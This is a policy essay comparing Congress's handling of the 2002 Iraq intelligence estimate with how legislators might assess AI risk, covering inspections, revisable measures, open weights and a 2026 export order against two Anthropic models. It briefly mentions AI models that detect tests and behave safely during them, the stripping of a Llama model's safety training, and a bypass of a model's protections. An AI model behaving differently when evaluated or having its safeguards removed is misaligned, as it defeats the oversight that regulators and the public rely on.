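*Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, a survey published by The Hill in June 2007, gives a much higher figure. Twenty-two senators said they had read the whole estimate before the vote. The offices of 38 said that they had not or could not recall, six senators would not comment, and 30 did not reply.

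Neither figure is firm. The Post reportedly saw sign-in logs that supported its number, and The Nation's *Hillary's Political Horror Story* says that readers had to sign in. But the Intelligence Committee told The Hill that no record of readers existed. The figure of 22 relies on politicians' own accounts from almost five years later, when it was embarrassing not to have read the estimate, and Jackson suspects that it is inflated. A former senior intelligence aide told The Hill that the true number was below ten.

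The aides' count of six may still be too low. Eight of the nine Democrats on the Intelligence Committee said they had read the estimate, and the committee had received a copy and questioned Tenet about it. The figures would be easier to reconcile if the aides had counted only visitors from outside the committee, but there is no evidence that they did. Still, it is safe to say that most senators and almost all House members did not read the document.

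### How the readers voted

Reading the estimate did not reliably turn senators against the war. At least half of the 22 who said they had read it voted for the resolution. Eight of the 22 were Republicans, and only one Republican senator voted no, so at least seven of those eight supported it. The Democrats among the 22 who voted for it included Joseph Biden, Dianne Feinstein, Jay Rockefeller and Evan Bayh.

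The Senate as a whole supported the war resolution by 77 to 23, so senators who read the estimate may have been more likely than others to vote no. That would not prove that reading it changed their minds, since senators who already had doubts had more reason to read it. Patrick Leahy said the findings were "enough to have me vote against" the war, while Pat Roberts said they had led him to believe that Iraq had the weapons. Russ Feingold, who had seen only a draft at a closed hearing, voted no because the briefings did not convince him that the threat was imminent.

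Bob Graham, the Intelligence Committee's chairman, is the best-known reader of the estimate. In *Rushing Past Warning Signs*, his 2007 article for the St. Petersburg Times, he wrote that it had strongly influenced his vote against the resolution. He had noticed that the Energy and State Departments disputed the nuclear evidence. He had also asked Tenet who had verified the information from Iraqi exiles, and learned that nobody had.

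Graham told Senate Democrats to read the assessment at a party meeting on 8 October, according to The Washington Times (2007). The Congressional Record's *Authorization of the Use of United States Armed Forces Against Iraq* (2002) shows that the next day he urged the whole Senate to read the classified reports, which he called "much sharper" than the public version.

But even Graham missed a good deal. Frontline's 2006 interview *Sen. Bob Graham* asked whether he had believed the claims about mobile laboratories and chemical and biological weapons. He replied, "I accepted that," and explained that there had been no particular dissent. He had found the weak nuclear evidence through the footnotes, but no agency had objected to the main claim on biological weapons, and he did not press the point.

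His 2007 account of the debate also differs from the Congressional Record. He recalled telling senators that those who gave the president power to make war would have "blood on their hands". The Record shows that he used the phrase about senators who denied that attacking Iraq would increase the risk of terrorism at home. He was arguing for an amendment against five terrorist groups, not disputing the claims about Iraq's weapons. If the committee's chairman could misremember his own published speech, other senators' recollections of what they had read also deserve some caution.

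### What else members could vote for

Members had several alternatives to the resolution. The Congressional Research Service lists the main ones, all of which failed.

| Proposal | What it would have done | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee (House) | Seek a settlement through the United Nations, by inspections and other peaceful means | 72 | 355 |
| Spratt (House) | Authorise force under a new Security Council resolution on Iraq's weapons | 155 | 270 |
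| Kucinich (House) | Require a report on the effect on US security before troops were deployed | 101 | 325 |
| Graham (Senate) | Authorise force against five terrorist groups as well as Iraq | 10 | 88 |
| Byrd (Senate) | State that Congress kept its power to declare war, and limit any extra authority to a clear threat of imminent attack | 14 | 86 |
| Levin (Senate) | Authorise force only after a new Security Council resolution | 24 | 75 |
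| Byrd (Senate) | End the authority after 12 months, unless extended | 31 | 66 |
| Durbin (Senate) | Replace the "continuing threat posed by Iraq" with an "imminent threat" from its weapons | 30 | 70 |

The count for Graham's amendment comes from a motion to set it aside, which passed by 88 to 10.

Carl Levin's amendment divided his own party, with 22 Democrats for it and 28 against (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 235*). More Democrats supported Robert Byrd's proposed time limit, with 29 in favour and 19 against (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 232*). Only 23 senators opposed the final resolution, so at least eight of the 31 who had voted for a time limit then voted for the war without one.

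Byrd's limit was fairly mild. The president could have extended the authority for a year at a time by certifying that military operations required it, unless Congress passed a law to stop him. The Congressional Record for 10 October shows that the Senate allowed 20 minutes for the debate. Joseph Lieberman objected that a deadline would help Iraq plan its actions around it. Biden replied that President Bush had asked for the power to go to war, not for war itself, so a year was reasonable. He added that cutting off money later would be useless, because no one would vote to leave troops without ammunition.

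John McCain asked what about the threat would change in 12 months. Congress could learn more about the threat even if the threat itself stayed the same, and within five months inspectors were back in Iraq and finding little.

None of these proposals disputed the claim that Iraq had weapons, and opponents of the war often accepted it. Feingold told the Senate that Iraq's chemical and biological weapons were a genuine threat, but objected that the administration kept changing its reasons for an invasion. So the 23 votes against the resolution do not show that 23 senators had recognized that the estimate was wrong.

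### The election and the calendar

Americans would elect a new House and a third of the Senate on 5 November, less than four weeks after the vote. Byrd complained that senators had to decide in a "hyped up, politically charged atmosphere in an election year". Edward Kennedy pointed out that the Senate had debated the resolution for only two days before its leaders moved to limit debate. Earlier that session it had spent 21 days on an education bill and 18 on a farm bill.

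It is hard to say how many votes the election changed. Every House seat was up for election that November, yet most House Democrats voted no, while most Senate Democrats voted yes. Senators may have been thinking about a later election. John Kerry, Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton, John Edwards and Chris Dodd all voted yes and ran for president in 2004 or 2008. The election did leave members less time to read the estimate, since most were also campaigning.

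### What British members had

Members of the British Parliament voted five months later but had less to read. Most could not see the Joint Intelligence Committee's papers, so they relied on the September dossier, ministers' statements and the public reports of United Nations inspectors. In February 2003 the government released a second paper on Iraq, part of which officials had copied without attribution from a published academic article.

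On 18 March the Commons first voted on an amendment stating that the case for war had not yet been established. It failed by 217 votes to 396. The amendment let members say they were unconvinced more directly than any of the American amendments did.

Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary who had resigned from the cabinet the day before the vote, came close to the truth when he told the Commons that Iraq probably had no weapon of mass destruction it could deliver against a city, although he thought it probably still had battlefield chemical munitions. He had asked what kind of weapon the government meant, a point the dossier's 45-minute claim left unclear.

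### Who in Congress could read an AI assessment

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027, when they gain the power to subpoena witnesses and documents. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that members have promised, including one into the chip-maker Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

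Committees on commerce, science, the armed services, intelligence and other subjects currently share responsibility for AI. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026) reports a proposal for a Senate committee devoted to AI. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a committee drawn from both houses, mainly because of the danger that AI could take over AI research.

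A specialist committee could hire people who understand AI capability tests and keep them long enough to follow several models. But the Senate already had a specialist committee in 2002. Most of its members seem to have read the estimate, while most other senators did not. A new committee would help more if it had to send every legislator a short note on the dissents and the weakest evidence before a vote.

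Members of Congress have access to classified papers by virtue of the office they hold and do not need a security clearance, but their staff do. The executive branch may still withhold material. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress as a Consumer of Intelligence Information*, the executive branch denies that it has a legal duty to share all national intelligence, the intelligence committees disagree, and no court has settled the matter.

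A security clearance can give a legislative aide access to only some of the evidence about AI. The government has classified its tests of AI models' hacking skills, but a company's unredacted risk report is usually a commercial secret, and even the highest clearance gives an aide no right to see it. A committee would need the company's consent or a subpoena.

Someone also has to understand the assessment. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff to use AI, told House appropriators in March that staff feel behind and overwhelmed. The House's AI centre had no dedicated staff or money. Wilson was describing trouble with everyday tools and asking for a new office to fix it, so the testimony is only indirect evidence about reading a technical assessment. Still, an aide who has never used an AI model will find it harder to judge a test of a model's capabilities.

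### Technical advice since 1995

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and its specialists studied new technologies at the request of committees. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, and no single body replaced it. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, has a science and technology assessment office.

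The old office might have helped with the aluminium tubes, since an engineer with access to the estimate could have questioned the comparison with Zippe's centrifuge. But its full studies often took a year or more, and Congress had nine days. A new office would need staff who could read a document overnight as well as write long reports.

Three recent proposals would improve Congress's technical advice:

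- At the end of October 2026 five House members from both parties introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, according to ARLnow's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). It is the latest of several attempts to revive the old office, as Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, notes. Unless it passes before 3 January, its sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress.
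- National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) is a draft that would give the Government Accountability Office's existing team a basis in law for ten years, with $13.4 million a year. The team would recruit AI specialists and give classified or unclassified briefings on request.
- The same commission drafted a second bill, National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), to create a science and technology adviser for Congress. Any single member could ask the adviser for an assessment. Federal agencies would have to supply information unless the law prohibited it.

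The second draft has the feature most useful to a doubtful member, because it would let members ask questions without a committee's permission. But either house could remove the adviser by a simple resolution, which might discourage unwelcome advice before a close vote. Technology executives would also contribute to the monthly briefings, so members could again be hearing from people with an interest in the decision.

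Expanding the existing team looks like the quickest option, because it already has staff and the draft expressly covers classified briefings. But more advice will achieve little if members do not use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new office has to become the place where members bring their questions early. The experience of 2002 supports that view, since the dissents were available in the vault but few people went to read them.

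### Two hours with the document

At two minutes a page, the estimate would have taken about three hours to read. Technical reports on new AI models can run to more than 200 pages. A member with two hours should therefore start with the parts most likely to change a vote, which come first in the following order.

1. **Five minutes: write down what the vote depends on.** In 2002 that meant deciding whether the case for war required Iraq to have weapons now, or only to be able to make them. For an AI bill, it might be whether a model can help a novice make a known weapon.
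2. **Fifteen minutes: read the summary and mark the claims that matter.** The member would have marked the statements that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.
3. **Twenty-five minutes: find every dissent.** A cleared aide should have flagged them beforehand, because they were scattered. They would have led the member to the disputes over the tubes, the nuclear conclusion and the drones. With AI, the aide would also have to look outside the document for objections from independent evaluators.
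4. **Thirty minutes: read the evidence for the two most important claims.** The member would have found the admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile. For an AI model, this is the time to read how many people took part in a test, which version they used and what the evaluators could not examine.
5. **Ten minutes: compare the public version.** The member would have noticed that the White Paper lacked both that admission and the names of the dissenting agencies.
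6. **Twenty-five minutes: question an author and a dissenter separately.** An Energy Department analyst could have pointed to the identical rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors. On the mobile factories, the member could have asked which American had questioned the main source.
7. **Ten minutes: write down what is still unknown and ask for answers before the vote.** In 2002 the list would have included any sample, production record or checked witness showing that Iraq had made chemical or biological weapons since the inspectors left.

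Steps three and four would have shown that the nuclear case was seriously disputed. The weakness of the biological claim was much harder to detect, because no footnote pointed to it. A member would have had to ask about Curveball, and might have received a confident but wrong answer.

After two hours of reading, a careful member would probably still have believed that Iraq had some chemical or biological weapons, but she would have known that this was an inference based on little recent evidence. A member voting for war because of a possible Iraqi nuclear bomb would have had good reason to vote no, or at least to support Levin's amendment.

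## Choosing a measure that can be revised

Before it voted, Congress could not find out whether Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, but it could decide what would happen if better evidence arrived. United Nations inspectors began gathering such evidence in Iraq on 27 November 2002, less than seven weeks after the Senate vote, and stayed until 18 March 2003.

### Sixteen weeks of inspections

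The UN commission UNMOVIC looked for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons. It made 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors, according to the Committee of Privy Counsellors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for nuclear work and made 237 inspections at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

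UNMOVIC's main discovery was that Al Samoud 2 missiles broke the UN's range limit. Its inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 70 of them and ran out of time to destroy another 25. They also found a few old, empty chemical munitions and some expired growth medium. Britain had given them leads on 19 sites, and they examined nine. One held 223 illegally imported missile engines and another held nuclear documents from 1991, but they found no chemical or biological weapons at any of the nine.

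Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported to the Security Council on 7 March 2003. His inspectors had sampled air, water and soil, and driven about 2,000 kilometres in three weeks with radiation detectors. IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the text of his report, says that most Iraqi industrial sites had deteriorated badly since the 1990s, which would have made it harder to restart a nuclear programme. ElBaradei also reported that the documents behind reports of a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were "not authentic".

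He concluded that Iraq had probably not wanted the aluminium tubes for centrifuges and, if it had, was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. IAEA inspectors later told the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they had found 13,000 finished rockets at the Nasser factory. Iraq had stored many of its older tubes outdoors, where they corroded, and expected to run out of good ones in 12 to 18 months. This explained why it wanted more tubes and why it had asked for a protective coating that the old ones lacked.

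The inspectors did not prove that Iraq had disarmed. UNMOVIC thought that 10,000 litres of anthrax might still exist, and it reported in May 2003 that the inspections had not shortened the list of unresolved questions. Its chairman, Hans Blix, later wrote that he had privately felt at the time that Iraq still had banned items. The inspectors were closer to an answer on nuclear weapons. In January, ElBaradei had told the Council that with Iraqi cooperation his agency could give "credible assurance" within a few months that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, as UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003) reported.

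A few more months of inspections would have meant paying to keep an army in the Gulf as a threat, as well as paying for the inspectors. ElBaradei noted in March 2003 that Iraq had become more cooperative in the previous three weeks, "possibly as a result of ever-increasing pressure". Much of that pressure came from the army, which governments could not keep there indefinitely.

### Why the findings changed so little

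The 2002 estimate named the Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute as a possible site for making biological agents. Analysts had seen new construction and more activity there, and Curveball had said that scientists used the site to test the output of the mobile factories. The inspectors visited and found no sign of weapons work, which analysts attributed to the inspectors' inexperience and to skilled deception.

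CIA and DIA analysts later told Senate staff that the activity was also consistent with ordinary public health work, and a CIA analyst recalled that Iraq had run "some huge vaccination campaigns" in those years. A CIA biological weapons analyst knew of no attempt to estimate how much activity the campaigns would have caused at a vaccine institute.

The CIA treated the IAEA's work on the tubes in much the same way. It wrote papers rejecting the finding and suggesting that Iraq was fooling the inspectors, but gave few details of what they had found. Most of these papers went only to senior policymakers, who would have had trouble using them to judge the dispute.

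After it published the September dossier, the JIC in London wrote mainly about terrorism, Iraq's military plans and how Saddam Hussein would handle the inspectors. It wrote no new assessment of the nuclear programme, despite the IAEA's findings. On 7 December Iraq gave the UN a declaration of almost 12,000 pages about its weapons. The JIC produced an "initial assessment" eleven days later but never followed it up. Lord Butler's committee found this "odd", since the declaration mattered to the legal case for war.

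Officials received a great deal of intelligence about Iraqi concealment that winter, including 32 updates and 19 daily highlights. More than four-fifths of the reports from human sources that influenced the JIC on concealment came from two people. Butler's committee was surprised that neither policymakers nor the intelligence agencies had formally re-evaluated the older intelligence as the inspections kept producing little. Officials had noticed the lack of evidence, but they treated it as a problem of persuasion, and the committee found papers in which they worried about its effect on public opinion.

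Congress did not require anyone to reassess the intelligence after it authorised force against Iraq. The U.S. Congress' *Authorization for Use of Military Force Against Iraq Resolution of 2002* (2002) let the president use force "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate". He had to tell the leaders of both houses that diplomacy alone would not work, but he could make that judgement himself and send it as late as 48 hours after the fighting began. He also had to report every 60 days on what he had done and on plans for the aftermath, but he did not have to say whether the intelligence still held up. The law had no expiry date and did not require a second vote.

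Members who changed their minds could have tried to pass a new law, but overriding a presidential veto would have required two-thirds of both houses. The authorisation stayed in force for almost two decades after Saddam Hussein's death, and the Trump administration cited it in 2020 to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Congress repealed it in a defence bill that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025). The Senate had agreed to the repeal by unanimous consent.

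### Errors in the other direction

The analysts who expected the worst in 2002 were partly reacting to an earlier underestimate. In September 1990 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) judged that Iraq would need at least three years to start making material for a nuclear bomb, and another year to make enough for one. It assumed that Iraq was using only centrifuges. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had explored four methods of enriching uranium and had made the most progress with a different one, which used powerful magnets. In October 1991 the JIC concluded that without the war Iraq could have had its first weapon by 1993.

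In 1995 Iraq admitted that in August 1990, the month it invaded Kuwait, it had begun a crash programme to build a bomb within a year, using nuclear material under international safeguards. The JIC had considered this possibility but thought it virtually impossible in the time available. Iraq did not have enough material and abandoned the plan, but a government that had relied on the JIC's central estimate would have been wrong about what Iraq was attempting.

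The JIC had also made a large mistake the other way. In November 1990 a single new report led it to put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 15,000 to 22,000 tonnes. Before the fighting started it cut the estimate to between 6,000 and 10,000 tonnes, assuming that Iraq's factories had run at full capacity for two years. Iraq later declared that it had made 3,859 tonnes over the programme's whole history and had used most of it against Iran. Inspectors could not fully verify that number, but if it is even roughly right, even the lower estimate was far too high.

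Butler's committee found that the underestimate had influenced later assessments more than the overestimate, "when both should have been as deserving of attention". After May 1991, the JIC also stopped explaining that its chemical figure was a worst case. Iraq's lower declarations then looked dishonest by comparison, although Iraq had given plenty of other reasons to distrust it.

An underestimate is easier to remember because it may end in a disaster that everyone sees, while the harm from an overestimate is often spread out or hidden. People who assess AI could also remember underestimates more readily, although past forecasts were too low on mathematics and too high on novices' laboratory work. An assessor who adds a safety margin should state its size each time so that later readers can subtract it.

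### The argument over acting before proof

In his Cincinnati speech, President Bush said that "we cannot wait for the final proof", because it might come as a mushroom cloud. His evidence was wrong, but his reasoning is not absurd. If the harm would be enormous and the warning short, a government that insists on certainty will act too late.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues, proposes strict requirements that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain milestones and relax if progress slowed. The paper warns that AI could advance faster than governments can write rules, and argues that society should prepare for the largest risks well before they appear. It also calls for developers of the most powerful models to make a case that their systems are safe.

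Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 for reasons that could also lead a legislator to hold back. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security while hindering useful work. He said any solution should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. A year later he signed the narrower law on frontier models that is now in force.

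*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, argues that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base drastic policies on it. It adds that limiting powerful AI to a few companies could make matters worse by concentrating power and leaving everyone dependent on a handful of systems. The essay recommends measures that would help whichever view of AI turns out to be right, such as better defences against hacking and more research to reduce the uncertainty.

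The *International AI Safety Report* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma," in which early measures may prove unnecessary but waiting may leave a society unprepared. The Princeton argument is strong against a permanent restriction based on a guess, but much weaker against a brief delay to run a test, since the delay helps reduce uncertainty. Bengio and his colleagues proposed requirements that could be relaxed. A legislator who finds both arguments plausible can look for a measure that imposes little burden if it proves unnecessary.

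### A decision with invented figures

Suppose officials must decide what to do about a new model that may be dangerous. If they restrict a harmless model, the country loses benefits worth 10. If they allow the release of a dangerous one, the loss is 50. They could also hold the release for 30 days, the longest period of early access under the June 2026 executive order. The hold causes a loss of 1 and allows time for a test, whose result officials then follow. The test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous.

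Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model is dangerous. The expected costs are:

Restrict: 10 × (1 − p)

Release: 50 × p

Hold and test: 1 + 0.1 × 50 × p + 0.1 × 10 × (1 − p) = 2 + 4p

In the last line, the first term is the cost of the hold, the second is the chance that the test passes a dangerous model, and the third is the chance that it fails a harmless one.

| Probability of danger | Restrict | Release | Hold and test |
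|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | **1.0** | 2.1 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 15.0 | **3.2** |
| 95% | **0.5** | 47.5 | 5.8 |

Holding has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between about 4% and 57%. On these figures, an adviser who puts it at 10% and another who puts it at 50% should both vote for the hold.

Outside that range, the test is not worth running. If the officials start at 2% and the test indicates danger, the probability rises only to about 16%. They should still release the model, because restricting it becomes the better choice at just under 17%. If they start at 95% and the test finds nothing, the probability is still 68% and they should still restrict it. Before anyone pays for a test, a legislator should ask which result would change the decision.

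The choice also depends heavily on the test's accuracy. At 30%, the hold is better than an immediate restriction only if the test is right at least 73% of the time. Suppose that dangerous models often detect the test and behave safely during it, so that it catches only half of them but still clears 90% of the harmless ones. The expected loss from holding and following the result then rises to 9.2, and an immediate restriction is better.

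The figure of 50 is the least certain. If a dangerous release would cause a loss of 500, holding has the lowest expected loss even at a 2% chance of danger. People who disagree about AI policy often agree roughly on the odds but have very different disasters in mind, and an average cannot settle which disaster they should plan for. The example also adds up losses as if the same people bore them, although a delay may cost one company a great deal and a release may harm people who never used the model.

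The calculation leaves out rivals, who may release something similar during the 30 days, and developers, who may learn to train for the test. It also assumes that officials choose only once, when in practice they might hold a model, release it to a few users and restrict it later if something went wrong. Most importantly, it treats a needless restriction as a modest loss. In 2003 governments invaded Iraq on a mistaken assessment, which did far more harm than continuing the inspections would have, and no later finding could undo it. Voting for a measure because it is "cautious" makes sense only after asking what harm it would do if the threat isn't there.

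### Ways to build in another look

Legislators can make a measure respond to new evidence in several ways. These methods differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts, and so in which kind of mistake they correct.

| Instrument | If the assessor exaggerated the danger | If the assessor missed the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The restriction ends unless legislators renew it | A restriction that is still needed may lapse |
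| Condition tied to a named finding | The restriction does not start, or it ends, when the evidence fails to appear | Nothing happens until someone makes the finding |
| Staged release | Most users wait for a harmless model | Fewer people are exposed, and the developer can stop |
| Licence with a review date | The developer loses time until the review | The model stays in use until the regulator withdraws the licence |
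| Compulsory retesting | A better result gives grounds to lift the restriction | A later test may catch the problem, if someone has to act on it |

With an **expiry date**, a law's supporters need a majority to renew it, rather than those who doubt the evidence needing one to repeal it. But the date has to fall before the step that can't be undone. Senator Byrd's amendment would have limited the Iraq war authorization to 12 months, ending in October 2003, but the invasion began that March. The amendment would have forced a debate about the occupation but left the president free to start the war.

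Renewal can also become routine. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry clause works better if it requires a fresh assessment some weeks before the vote, so that members have something new to consider.

**Conditions tied to named findings** would have better addressed the problem in 2002. The amendments by Levin and Spratt authorised force only under a new Security Council resolution. American and British diplomats sought one early in 2003 and gave up. According to a Congressional Research Service report on the inspections, inspectors had found some undeclared activity, but not enough to convince a majority of the Council. Under either amendment, the president would then have had to ask Congress again, after the inspectors had reported.

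Even so, a vote by diplomats is an imperfect measure of evidence, because governments also vote according to their interests. A condition on an AI model should name the required finding, such as "an independent evaluator has shown that the model can help a novice make a known weapon", and say who decides whether the condition has been met. If the developer or the official who wants to act decides alone, the condition adds very little. In 2003, the president met a condition of this kind by making his own determination about diplomacy.

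It also matters which side has to produce the finding. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for these protections, and that it might relax them if further tests showed the model had not. Anthropic therefore took the precaution while in doubt and required evidence to remove it. That is reasonable when the precaution blocks few questions, but it would be much harder to justify for a measure that shut a company down.

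**Staged release** is the most familiar of these instruments in AI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had probably overestimated the danger, and researchers waited about nine months for the full model as a result. Anthropic stages access by user instead of model size, limiting Mythos to approved organisations. Staging only delays release unless early users can report problems and someone is looking for them.

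**Licences with review dates** are common in medicine. The European Union can approve a promising drug on incomplete evidence for one year at a time, on condition that the company finishes its studies. The United States has a similar scheme without the annual renewal, but reviews are less useful when a drug can stay on sale while its maker appeals. In 2011 the Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on early evidence and required a larger trial. In 2019 the trial showed no benefit, but the company contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on sale until 2023.

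American export licences normally last four years, which is a very long time in AI, though officials can suspend or revoke them sooner. The EU's AI Act gives developers a quicker route. If the Commission places a model in the "systemic risk" category, its developer can present new reasons and ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal. Critics who think the Commission has been too lenient have no equivalent right, though the scientific panel can send an alert.

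**Compulsory retesting** suits AI because a model's abilities can grow after release, as users find new methods and developers give it new tools. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, generally expects a developer to update its risk report on its most capable model at least every six months. The IAEA had planned something similar for Iraq. ElBaradei told the Council that his inspectors would use cameras to monitor factories that might be able to make centrifuge parts around the clock, make unannounced visits, and reassess Iraq's abilities indefinitely. If they had wrongly cleared Iraq in 2003, this monitoring would have given them further chances to discover the mistake.

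None of these instruments would have been enough in London or Washington without someone responsible for acting on the results. Inspectors were in effect retesting Iraq every day that winter, and their reports reached the right offices. A law could require the agency that made the original assessment to send the legislature a new one within perhaps 30 days of any major contrary finding. People who wrote the first assessment will tend to defend it, so someone else should review the second.

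### What no later decision can recall

A government can revoke an export licence quickly, but that does not bring back goods already shipped. Once advanced chips are in a foreign data centre, the exporting country has no power to seize them there, and the owner can resell them or move them to a third country. Officials can still block spare parts, software updates and further shipments, but this hurts the buyer only gradually. When a customer rents computing power instead, the data centre keeps the chips and can cut off access the same day, so a mistaken decision to allow a rental is easier to correct than a mistaken sale.

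Published model weights are even harder to recall. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's help. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded them. Unlike a chip, which can only be in one place, a file can be copied for almost nothing, and nobody can count the copies.

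People can also remove a model's protections after it is published. Later in 2023, Gade, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed in *BadLlama* that they could remove the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. A developer that discovers a published model is more dangerous than expected can release a safer version, but cannot make anyone switch to it.

A developer that keeps the weights and lets people use the model over the internet has more options. It can add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two models for 18 days in June 2026. It still can't take back answers the model has already given, or weights that someone has stolen.

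Legislators can still allow open weights, which let outsiders study a model properly and let small companies and other countries use it without depending on an American firm. But releasing the weights should be the last step in any staged plan, after the model has been in use for some months under the developer's control, and it deserves more testing than a release that the developer can reverse. In the earlier example, a hosted model that turned out to be dangerous might cause a loss of 20 instead of 50, because the developer could withdraw it after the first harm. Releasing it at once would then have the lowest expected loss if the probability of danger were below about 11%, compared with about 4% for a release that nobody can undo.

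## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, taken through the steps

In June 2026 the US government used export law to stop foreigners from accessing two AI models hosted by Anthropic. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Officials reversed the order 18 days later. Congress had no part in it, and members learned about it from the news.

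### From the executive order to the letter

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up the voluntary scheme for early government access to new models. It gave the agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI hacking skills and to set the threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". It puts the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models qualify. Officials had not finished this work when they acted against Anthropic ten days after the order, so they had no agreed threshold.

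Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a single model, on 9 June. Fable was the public version and had stronger protections, while Mythos went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The later 5.2 versions were also split between a better-protected public model and one limited to a small group of partners. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had told the company that the June release would be the first test case for the executive order.

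Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable's protections, and the government heard about it. On Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic. A source close to the company told Fox Business that in the first call, the officials asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes and gave no details.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter applied "until further notice" and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic disabled both models within hours.

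The company's technical staff held talks with officials through the weekend and met them at the Commerce Department on Monday. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

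### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this notification an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect at once, without public notice or comment.

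Both powers apply to exports, and it is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as one. The user types a request and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown points to three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export bureau treated remote use of software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

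Commerce has two arguments on its side. Export rules also cover "technology", which includes information needed to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reasons that a model's answers could qualify if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. Commerce could also argue that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both arguments strained. Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and the rules do not normally treat the possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it.

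The order was also broader than the stated danger. The regulation concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, including Canadians and foreign engineers at Anthropic. Export law fits best where an employee handles the weights directly, and few of the people who lost access did.

Legion, a legal software company with staff in Canada that uses Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it had asked for without settling the legal question.

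Critics also accused the administration of breaking its own executive order, which disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, but the disclaimer is narrower than they suggest. Trump wrote that nothing in that section of the order authorises a licence requirement, and elsewhere he preserved the powers departments have under other laws. The letter therefore went against the spirit of the order, but its legality depends on the export statutes.

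### What the bypass released

Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published in Dawn. He gave no evidence for this in the letter and did not say what those services might do with the models.

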